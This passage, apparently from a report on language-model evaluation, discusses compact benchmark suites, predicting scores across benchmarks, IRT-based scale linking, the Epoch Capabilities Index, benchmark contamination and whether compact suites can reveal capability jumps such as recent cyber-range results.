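The methods fitted to past results did worse than random sampling in every setting, which Ling and colleagues take as a sign that such fitting can hurt under a shift. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because tinyBenchmarks, Anchor Points and SparseEval had already done worse than random sampling on text benchmarks in the main comparison, which involved no deliberate shift. ZipBench's result is more informative, because it beat random sampling in that comparison and did worse only under the shift.

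BestRand had 10% to 14% less error than random sampling in all five settings. If different items are hard for a new model, matching the subset to the old models may stop helping. However, the estimate is still a plain average, with no fitted weights that could distort it.

### Predicting other benchmarks for later models

Smola chose five benchmarks using older models and used them to predict newer models' scores on the other benchmarks. As a control, the last column of the table gives the average R² of facility location when the same models are split at random into groups of the same sizes.

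| Score matrix and split | Old models | New models | Facility location | Explained variance | Random choice | Facility location, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite, first release and later ones | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| MTEB, before and after March 2026 | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.647 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard version 2, January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.698 |
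| Epoch AI, July 2024 | 83 | 194 | 0.882 | 0.286 | 0.588 | 0.365 |
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.511 | 0.409 |
| Epoch AI, July 2025 | 164 | 113 | 0.462 | 0.481 | 0.341 | 0.417 |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 194 | 83 | 0.441 | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.408 |

Facility location was at or near the top on the first three matrices. Hub ranking did slightly better on MTEB, with 0.751, but only 24 of the 57 new models had a score on any benchmark it chose, compared with 50 for facility location. In Epoch AI's collection, the ranking of the methods changed with the cutoff, and the methods were also tested on different sets of models. At the July 2024 cutoff, 65 new models had scores on the benchmarks chosen by facility location, but only 12 had scores on those chosen by explained variance. Each row comes from a single split, so the table can't show how much the results would vary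 with another set of old models.

High values of R² can be misleading here, because Smola measures errors against the old models' average. If the new models are all much stronger, a method can get a high R² just by predicting higher scores for them. Using the new models' own average instead lowers facility location's R² from 0.718 to 0.371 on HELM Lite, from 0.734 to 0.515 on MTEB, and from 0.635 to −0.963 at Epoch AI's January 2025 cutoff, where no method was above zero. Given those last two figures, about 81% of the squared distance between the new scores and the old averages came from the general rise in scores. A tester could have used the five benchmarks to see that the new models were much stronger than the old ones, but not to compare the new models with one another on the remaining benchmarks.

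Scores for new model families were also harder to predict in some of these matrices. When Smola held out each family in turn, facility location's R² fell only from 0.919 to 0.899 on MMLU, but from 0.767 to 0.621 on MTEB and from 0.719 to 0.382 on HELM Lite. On MTEB, R² ranged from 0.318 for Jina AI's models to 0.868 for Minish Lab's. Leaving out a family barely changed which benchmarks facility location chose on these three matrices. The loss must therefore come mainly from the predictions, because scores in the new families relate to one another differently.

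### Why the tests disagree

Random items from a benchmark are direct evidence about that benchmark, so the plain average and the weighting estimator work even if a new model follows none of the past patterns. A tester who has run only science and coding benchmarks has no such evidence about office tasks. If the relation between them has changed, the tester can't correct the prediction from those results. Running 50 random items from the skipped benchmark would give a rough check. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the plain average of 50 items was off by nearly 5 points, which is precise enough to reveal a 15-point error in the prediction.

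Predictions across benchmarks held up on the Open LLM Leaderboard despite this disadvantage, while regressions on items failed badly. The main reason is probably that the later models on the leaderboard were not much stronger as a group. People submit models of all sizes, and facility location predicted the 2025 submissions slightly better than it predicted randomly held-out models, which would be surprising if most of the submissions fell outside the range of the older models. The date test by Ling and colleagues and BenchPress's test on 27 later releases also don't require the newer models to be stronger. In the BenchPress test, the typical error was about 5.7 points once five scores were known.

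A whole-benchmark score averages hundreds of results, so it contains little noise, and a regression on it is pulled less towards the past mean than a regression on 50 single answers. This helps only while new models score below the maximum on the chosen benchmarks.

The tests therefore indicate that fitted rules can work well for later models, and often for new families, if the models' scores stay within the range used to fit the rules. For models well above that range, the safest choice is a random sample from each benchmark that matters. The weighting estimator offers a modest improvement over the random sample alone.

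### Choosing different items for each model

A tester can also try to find the source models that most resemble the target and rely on those. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, developed a method called TailoredBench for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Cluster the items by all source models' results and keep ten central items as a probe, the same ten for every target model.
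2. Run the target model on the probe and keep the source models whose results are closest to its own.
3. Cluster all the items again, using only those source models. Keep the ten probe items as cluster centres and add 10 to 30 new centres.
4. Run the target model on the new centres and estimate its results on all other items from the centre of each item's cluster.

The last step adjusts for difficulty. Let $c$ be the target model's result on a cluster's centre, and let $m$ and $m'$ be the similar source models' average results on the centre and on another item in the cluster. The estimated result on the other item is

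$$c'=(c+0.5)\,\frac{m'+0.5}{m+0.5}-0.5.$$

If 80% of the similar models solved the centre, 60% solved the other item, and the target model solved the centre, the estimate for the other item is 1.5 × 1.1/1.3 − 0.5 = 0.77. If the target failed the centre instead, the estimate is −0.08, which is not a valid probability but adds little error to an average over a whole benchmark.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks with more than 300 models in total. With 20 to 40 items per model, the mean absolute error was on average 31.4% lower than that of whichever competing method did best: random sampling, Anchor Points or tinyBenchmarks. The gain was largest on HellaSwag, where 20 items gave an error of 2.0 points instead of 6.0. On POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that aren't in an image, the error with 40 items was slightly higher, at 3.2 points instead of 3.1. The comparison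 did not include ridge regression on a random sample, which might have narrowed the gap.

The test used a random split of the models, so it doesn't establish that tailoring helps with stronger models. It may not help, because the method can only match a new model to the source models it has. If a new model solves all ten probe items, its closest matches will be the strongest source models, even if they fail many harder items that the new model would solve.

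Tailoring also makes results harder to compare. Two target models are certain to share only the ten probe items, so one can score higher because its other items were easier. If scores are plain averages and their errors correlate at 0.5 when models answer the same items, giving the models entirely separate items makes the typical error in the gap between their scores 41% larger. TailoredBench's difficulty adjustment removes some of this extra error, and in the published tests its estimates ranked models better than every competing method. But someone comparing two models would still have to trust the adjustment, and couldn't check directly which model solved more of the same questions.

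TailoredBench's estimate for a model can depend on which other models are tested with it. In step 2, TailoredBench sets the number of source models to keep by comparing all the source and target models in the batch. Adding a target model can change that number, and therefore the items each model is tested on. To compare scores from different batches, testers would have to keep this number and the pool of source models the same.

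## Keeping scores comparable when the suite changes

Two models that solve every item in a compact suite get the same score, even if one is much more capable. Testers therefore have to add harder items as models improve, and scores on the new suite may not be comparable with scores on the old one. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Compact suites can become outdated faster. Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected five cheap benchmarks in 2026, and three of them (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500) are already among the 14 legacy evaluations in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

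Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates to its Intelligence Index to keep it stable during a run of major releases, then dropped GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it. In October, the firm removed three more benchmarks, added two, and upgraded three. On the new version, it reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. New releases may account for part of this, but anyone comparing the two versions directly would conclude that open models had suddenly fallen far behind. The firm launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one scale.

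Testers can sometimes postpone replacing tasks by grading them more finely. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks and traced much of their saturation to pass-or-fail grading. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when Hu graded them pass-or-fail against the median human. Finer grading also creates a new scale, but testers can apply it to saved runs of older models.

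### Linking through shared items or shared models

Item response theory sets the zero point and unit of ability by convention, so two separate fits produce two different scales. If both measure the same ability, a linear formula converts one to the other:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B.$$

*Linking* means estimating $A$ and $B$ from *anchors*, which are items or models that appear in both fits.

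Suppose a new suite keeps two items from the old one. The analyst fits it to results from newer models and sets their average ability to 0. These models are stronger than the old source models, so the shared items' difficulties fall from 1.0 and 2.2 on the old scale to −0.5 and 0.5 on the new one. Multiplying new-scale values by $A = 1.2$ and adding $B = 1.6$ recovers both old difficulties. A model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 2.8 on the old one. Without the conversion, it would look weaker than an old model with an ability of 1.5.

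With more anchors, no single line fits all of them exactly. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) estimates the two constants by matching the anchors' expected-score curves. It assumes only that the anchors are stable as a group, so some may become harder if others become easier.

Shared models work in the same way. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides each of five benchmarks into 6 to 50 subsets and calibrates each subset separately. Within each benchmark, the same 3,467 to 4,680 models answered every item, so their results link the subsets.

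### Placing a new benchmark with two anchor models

A tester who has only benchmark scores can still link a new benchmark to an old scale. Suppose the old scale puts model A at 130 and model B at 150, and a score $s$ (in percent) on the new benchmark depends on capability $C$ through the logistic formula:

$$\log\frac{s}{100-s}=\alpha\,(C-D).$$

The benchmark's difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$ are unknown, so the tester needs two anchor models. Model A, with a capability of 130, scores 20%, and model B, with a capability of 150, scores 50%. B's log-odds are 0, so $D = 150$. A's log-odds are −1.39, so $\alpha = 1.39/20 \approx 0.069$. A new model that scores 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which puts it 20 points above B, at 170.

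The result depends heavily on the two anchor scores. The last column shows how it changes if model B scores 55% instead, perhaps because of chance or different testing software.

| New model's score | Capability if B scored 50% | Capability if B scored 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 141 | 140 |
| 50% | 150 | 147 |
| 80% | 170 | 165 |
| 95% | 192 | 185 |

The error is small for models between the anchors and grows for stronger ones. Any such curve can fit two anchors perfectly, so the fit can't show that the formula is wrong. A third anchor would provide a check, and choosing a strong model for it would reduce the extrapolation.

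### Adding benchmarks while keeping old parameters fixed

When a benchmark joins a suite, an analyst can refit everything together, which is called *concurrent calibration*. But this changes the estimated abilities of models tested earlier. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, used *fixed-parameter calibration* from educational testing instead:

1. Fit a logistic model with several abilities to the first dataset, using the source models' responses.
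2. Choose anchors from it by clustering its items, as tinyBenchmarks does.
3. When a new dataset arrives, fit its items while holding the parameters of all earlier anchors fixed, then choose anchors from it too.
4. Estimate a target model's abilities from its answers to the accumulated anchors, and use them to predict its full scores.

They tested this with 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard and with 428 models on MMLU's 57 subjects. They added the datasets one at a time in random order and predicted the target models' accuracy on each new one. With 100 anchors per dataset, the mean absolute error was 2 to 3 points. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and full results.

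| Suite | Anchors per dataset | Random items, plain average | Everything refitted | Old parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU subjects | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Fixing the old parameters barely reduces accuracy, and the work needed to add a dataset stays constant. Random sampling does just as well with 50 items per MMLU subject, a fifth of all the questions. The method also needs many source models. On the leaderboard data, errors were unstable with 25 source models and became reliable at about 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination as anchors gave much larger errors than clustering did.

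Habba and colleagues found that the error did not grow as they added datasets, so mistakes did not noticeably accumulate across repeated calibrations. They did not test what happens when models change, because they used results from the same pool of models at every step. In real use, later datasets would come with stronger models, for which the old anchors might be too easy.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

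The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, although no model has run every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. They fitted the logistic formula from the two-anchor example to all the scores by least squares, estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. They left out models with three scores or fewer because the method needs models tested on several benchmarks to connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones.

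The zero point and unit are again arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, instead fixes the scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It also replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives every other model a 90% interval.

Slopes vary widely between benchmarks, even at the same difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level more sharply, and WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

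The index uses concurrent calibration, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Anyone comparing two models should take both values from the same version.

Several of the index's assumptions can fail, including the most basic one, that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone Fable led 167 to 164. If an update to the suite replaced mathematics benchmarks with coding ones, the order of these two models could reverse without either model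 changing.

The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the minimum and faulty items lower the maximum. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 95%, and the fit will underestimate the model. The Bayesian version also has to record scores of 100% as 99.9%, because its error distribution excludes exact zeros and ones. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The log-odds of 99.9% are 6.9 and those of 99.99% are 9.2, so a tiny change in the recorded score makes a large difference on the log-odds scale that the formula uses.

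The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate because few models do well on them. Most of the scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the fit somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Weighting is another weakness, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence even though the models' answers would be the same.

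### When items or graders change

Linking through shared items fails if the anchors have changed. Suppose the answers to both shared items in the earlier example leaked, so that newer models find each item half a unit easier than their ability would explain. The difficulties on the new scale are then −1.0 and 0 instead of −0.5 and 0.5. $A$ is still 1.2, but $B$ rises from 1.6 to 2.2, so every new model's converted ability is 0.6 too high. The analyst can't detect the error by comparing the two anchors, because they agree perfectly. If only a few of many anchors had leaked, they would stand out and the analyst could remove them.

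Item parameters can also shift for legitimate reasons, such as a new training method that makes one type of question easy. This looks much like a leak in the response matrix, because in both cases newer models do unexpectedly well on certain items. Testing the models on newly written items of the same type can separate the two explanations. If the improvement reflects real skill rather than memorised answers, it should carry over to the new items.

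Old models are safer anchors in one respect, because their weights are fixed and they can't learn answers that leak after training. But they may be too weak to solve anything in a new, harder benchmark. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to extend a scale upward. When a target model is outside the range of the existing items, an algorithm searches for new items that the model solves about half the time, and results from a panel of reference models place those items on the old scale. This works only if some models in the panel can solve the new items at least occasionally.

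Changing the grader can shift scores, just as changing the items can. In *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five language models grade the same answers, and the graders' leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. They added a leniency term for each grader to their item response model. With that correction, the abilities estimated from any one grader were within about 0.13 of the jointly estimated abilities on average, on a leaderboard spanning about 3 units, and no model moved by more than three places.

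Contamination can distort the measured distances between models while barely changing their ranking. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate that AI prices at constant capability fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination left the model rankings almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between models enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a renewed suite preserves the size of improvements.

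### Training towards a small suite

Developers can train towards a public compact suite more easily than towards a large collection, and doing so distorts every score inferred from the suite. BenchPress's predictions, for example, rise and fall with the average of a model's known standardized scores. If a developer raises a model's scores on all five chosen benchmarks by one standard deviation through training that improves nothing else, the model's relative strengths stay the same, so BenchPress raises its predictions for the other 128 benchmarks by one standard deviation each. In a full run of all 133, the same training would raise the average score by only 5/133, or about 0.04, of a standard deviation.

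In Smola's simulated leak, facility location and explained variance avoided the inflated benchmark. This is encouraging for leaks that occur before selection and affect only some models, because such leaks weaken a benchmark's correlations with the others. If all the strongest developers trained on the same benchmark, its correlations might stay high, and the selection rule could still select it. No selection rule can prevent developers from training towards the benchmarks once a tester announces them. Smola acknowledges that pruning could lead to overfitting on the selected set.

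Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate some models. Companies may publish only their best results. Epoch AI runs some evaluations itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but doesn't stop developers from training for particular benchmarks.

### Private items, rotation and full runs

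The most direct defence against models training on test items is to keep some items private. Patel and colleagues published 615 of their problems and withheld 205. If a future model does much better on the public problems than on the private ones, it has probably trained on them. All 820 were private when the researchers tested the first models, so those results show how scores on the two sets compare without a leak. However, if every answer were marked simply right or wrong, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of about 4 points for a model that solves half of each set, so a 3-point advantage could go unnoticed. Testing a model through its developer's servers also reveals the private questions to the developer, so Patel and colleagues rely on agreements that forbid training on the data.

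Replacing some items at each renewal limits how long developers can train on any one of them. The remaining items link the versions, but each link adds some error. As a rough guide, if the shared items have a discrimination of 1 and each fit uses about 100 source models, each difficulty has a standard error of about 0.22. Comparing two independent fits across 25 shared items then gives a standard error of $0.22\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{25} \approx 0.06$ for the shift between them. After ten renewals, independent errors would add up to about 0.2, or a fifth of the spread in ability among the source models. Keeping some items from the first version throughout would reduce this error, as long as models still fail some of them.

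As further safeguards, Smola recommends making certain benchmarks mandatory and running the whole suite periodically. The tester measures mandatory benchmarks directly, so training towards other benchmarks can't inflate the scores reported for the mandatory ones. Full runs add current results to the score matrix and show whether the inferred scores were too high.

Between full runs, a tester can check a model's inferred scores by running a few skipped benchmarks, chosen at random and not announced. Ten such checks of 50 items each, or 500 items in all, would probably reveal inferred scores that were consistently 10 points too high. BenchPress's typical error of about 5.7 points on later releases corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5 points if the errors are normally distributed. A 50-item sample adds a standard error of about 6.5 points for a model that solves 70% of the items.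 One comparison is therefore uncertain by about 11 points, but the average of ten is uncertain by only about 3.4 if the errors are independent.

No study has established how often testers should renew a suite, and Smola does not settle how quickly a selection becomes outdated. Ling and colleagues suggest testing compact suites on newly released models and refreshing them when their coverage or their ability to separate models declines. It is better to refresh a suite before models approach the maximum score, because scores near the maximum measure capability less precisely. In a toy calculation based on ECI data, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest private part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, locates a model to within 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4. Testers should also run the old and new suites side by side on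 several models before retiring the old one. If a company withdraws an older model before this comparison, testers can no longer use that model to link the two suites.

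## Whether a compact suite can reveal a capability jump

Even a suite that testers refresh regularly can miss a sudden gain in a single new model. A *capability jump* is a gain that is larger than testers would expect from past models, or spread differently across skills. A compact suite can reveal a jump in a skill it tests directly if some of its items are still hard enough, but it can't reliably reveal one in a skill whose score testers only infer.

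### Three kinds of jump

A model may improve at every task by more than the suite can measure. Suppose benchmark scores follow the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.1 per point of capability. The compact suite has a difficulty of 130, and a harder benchmark outside it has a difficulty of 170.

| Model | Capability | Score on the compact suite | Score on the harder benchmark |
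|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 160 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| New model with a usual gain | 165 | 97.1% | 37.8% |
| New model with a jump | 180 | 99.3% | 73.1% |

The jump is four times the usual gain, but the two new models differ by only 2.2 points on the compact suite. With 200 items, the standard error of a 97% score is 1.2 points, so the tester can't reliably distinguish an ordinary release from a jump. The same two models differ by 35 points on the harder benchmark.

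A model may instead improve sharply in only one skill, whose benchmark the tester dropped as redundant. Its scores on the compact suite then look ordinary, and so does the score the tester infers from them for the dropped benchmark.

Finally, general capability may start to rise faster, so that each release is a little further ahead than the old pace would suggest. Compact suites handle this case best, because the benchmarks they keep all rise together. The tester needs results from several releases to establish the new pace, and must keep adding harder items and linking them to the old scale.

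### The argument that compact suites miss jumps

The case against relying on a compact suite has four premises:

1. The tester doesn't run some benchmarks and estimates their scores from the others.
2. These estimates rest on relations among past models' scores.
3. A capability jump may break those relations.
4. When it does, the results on the benchmarks that the tester ran may look normal.

If all four hold, the suite can miss a jump completely. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across past models, and the tester keeps only one. The previous model was average on both. A new model gains 1 standard deviation on the benchmark kept and 3 on the one dropped. The predicted gain on the dropped benchmark is 0.9, and the typical error of such predictions for past models is

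$$\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 0.44.$$

If both benchmarks have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and the new model scores 55% on the one kept, the tester would predict 53.5% on the other, with a 95% interval from 41% to 66%. If the true score there is 85%, the prediction is off by 4.8 times its usual error. But the tester sees only the 55% score, which is an unremarkable one standard deviation above average.

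A better recovery rule can't fix this. A second new model could also score 55% on the kept benchmark but only 53.5% on the dropped one. The rule would have the same inputs for both models, so it would return the same estimate and interval. BenchPress's risk score has this limitation too. It depends partly on how much the predictors disagree, but they are all trained on the same past scores, so they can agree and still be wrong.

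The first premise doesn't hold for every compact suite. If the tester keeps 50 random items from each benchmark, the sample from the second benchmark gives about 85%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the jump is obvious. The argument applies to suites that skip whole benchmarks or leave out the items on which a new model would stand out.

### How often the relations break

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) gives an early example of the third premise. Ye, Fu and colleagues collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families on 313 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection contributed by researchers. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On randomly held-out results, the network had an R² of 0.95 and a root mean squared error of 5 points. They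 then held out the largest model of a family.

| Model held out | R² with none of its results | Error (points) | R² with a random tenth of its results | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| Largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 | 0.68 | 16.7 |

The low figure of 0.15 doesn't directly test a compact suite, because the network had no results for the large PaLM model. The last two columns come closer to doing so, since a random tenth of a model's results is roughly what a tester with a compact suite would have. For PaLM, the error was still more than three times as large as on the random split.

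Ye and colleagues connect this failure to emergent abilities, which appear only once models reach a certain size. Yet on the random split, the network predicted performance on tasks with known emergent abilities almost as well as on other tasks (R² of 0.94 versus 0.95), because its training data usually included the sudden rise in similar models or with other prompts. The network also predicted sudden gains that never happened.

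These models date from 2020 to 2022. BenchPress's test on 27 newly released models is more reassuring. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median error of 4.83 points when five of each model's scores are known. But median error is a poor measure of rare jumps. If one of a model's 30 hidden scores is 40 points higher than predicted and the rest are close, the median barely changes.

Some relations may also survive a jump. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute thinks skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a suite with good programming and agent benchmarks should also show a gain when attack skills improve. A tester would then know that something had changed, but not necessarily by how much. In the worked example, both scores rise, but the estimate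 is still 31.5 points too low.

### Benchmarks on which every past model scores zero

The benchmarks most likely to reveal a jump are often ones that no past model could do, but past results give no reason to keep them in a compact suite. If every source model scores zero on benchmark $j$, the standard deviation of its scores, $\sigma_j$, is zero. Its standardized scores are 0/0, so its correlations with other benchmarks are undefined.

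Other selection methods have the same problem with items that no source model solved. The results for such an item are constant, so they have no mutual information with the full scores, and mRMR gives the item a relevance of zero. Ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. Item response theory gives it an extremely high difficulty, so its Fisher information is close to zero for every past model.

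Checking predictions on held-out models makes the problem worse. If all past models score zero, predicting zero is exactly right for each held-out model, and the benchmark seems to be the most predictable in the suite.

Even the first success may not be enough for a correlation-based rule to select the benchmark. Suppose $M$ models have scores, and only the newest one has a score above zero. The correlation with another benchmark $k$ is then

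$$r_{jk}=\frac{z_k}{\sqrt{M-1}},$$

where $z_k$ is the newest model's standardized score on benchmark $k$. With 51 models and $z_k = 2$, the correlation is only 0.28, whether the newest model scored 5% or 95% on benchmark $j$. Facility location would give benchmark $j$ little credit beyond the 1 point for representing itself. Entropy would be more likely to select it, because the other benchmarks predict it badly.

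Researchers commonly remove such tests before selecting a suite. Ye and colleagues excluded BIG-bench subtasks on which every model scored zero. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed items with the same result for every model because they don't distinguish the models in that group. That is reasonable for describing existing models, but the removed items might distinguish a future one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included a benchmark in the BenchPress matrix only if at least eight models had scores on it, which excludes many new benchmarks until more developers report results.

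A suite chosen to predict past scores can also be poorly suited to testing frontier capabilities. BIG-bench Hard consists of 24 tasks that were difficult for earlier models. Ye and colleagues found that these tasks recovered scores on the rest of BIG-bench no better than 16 random tasks did. They therefore advise selecting tasks by hand when the aim is to test the frontier.

### A cyber test that went from no successes to all

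A recent example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Zero Energy, the institute's most difficult range, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no planted way in.

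OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at the range. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

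Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions:

- The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems.
- A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, although they had no login credentials.
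- The models had no internet access.

The institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its failures therefore don't prove that it lacked the ability. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are stronger evidence of ability, because a model with a success rate below 76% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row.

Pass-or-fail scoring may account for part of the change from no successes to all. Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of a task right. If it has an independent 90% chance of success at each step, it completes the task 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 74% of the time. In practice, a model can recover from some errors, but small gains in reliability can still produce a large jump in completed tasks. Recording how far each attempt gets would show progress before the first complete success.

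Other tests also showed a large gain. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared the same two models on several sets of cyber tasks, and average success on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A compact suite that included this benchmark would have shown that cyber skills had improved sharply. But no recovery rule could have learned how such a rise translates into success on Zero Energy, because the range was new and had no record of past successes.

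The example shows that a benchmark score can go from 0% to 100% between two models released about two months apart, which leaves little time to notice that an old prediction has stopped working. It doesn't prove that a compact suite would have missed the jump.

### Using capability indices to detect acceleration

A single index makes it easier to check whether general capability has started improving faster, and Ho and colleagues proposed using the Epoch Capabilities Index for this. But a few unusually good releases aren't enough to show whether the trend is faster or there was a one-time jump.

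Suppose the leading models' index values have been rising by 1 point a month, and the pace doubles to 2. One leading model comes out each month, and its value differs from the trend by a random error with a standard deviation σ of 3 points. The tester fits a straight line to the releases after the change and leaves its starting level free, so that a one-time jump doesn't count as a faster trend. With $n$ releases, the standard error of the slope is

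$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}.$$

A tester who knows the old pace and the date of the change needs 10 monthly releases for an 80% chance of a significant result. If inferring scores from a compact suite adds an independent error of 3 points to each value, the tester needs 12. In this example, the compact suite delays detection by two months, but even full testing takes most of a year.

However, the errors may not be independent. If developers gradually train more towards the suite's benchmarks, the index rises faster even if general capability doesn't. Testing more models wouldn't remove this error.

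The AI Security Institute's estimates of cyber capability illustrate the difficulty of identifying a capability jump. The institute measures a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model can complete at a given reliability, based on how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend as well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump, which results from two models can't settle.

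Epoch AI also expresses gaps between models as lags in time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The lag depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap. A gap of 6 points is a lag of six months if the leaders have been improving by 1 point a month, but only three months if they have been improving by 2. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models behind are catching up in capability. A tester also can't infer from it whether those models will repeat a particular jump. The AI Security Institute makes this point about whether open-weight models will match the recent cyber gains.

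Changes to the index can look like progress. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166. New scores or refitting could explain the difference, which equals two months of progress at the slower pace in the example. Testers should calculate trends using values from a single version of the index.

The size of a jump also depends on which models are compared. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had not released a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months. Argon was a large jump for Google's top line of models, but it was level with GPT-6 Astra and did not raise the highest score on the index.

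Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses a different question, whether AI is accelerating AI research. It concludes that AI is automating some parts of the research process but not significantly accelerating the whole. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

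An index can't by itself show whether faster, AI-assisted research caused a jump in a model's score, because more computing power can also raise the score. To separate the two causes, a laboratory also needs data on how much computing power it used and how much of the research its people did. A steadily rising index is some evidence against a large acceleration, but only if scores on its benchmarks are still well below the maximum. Near the maximum, a real acceleration could look like steady progress.

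### Keeping hard benchmarks at zero

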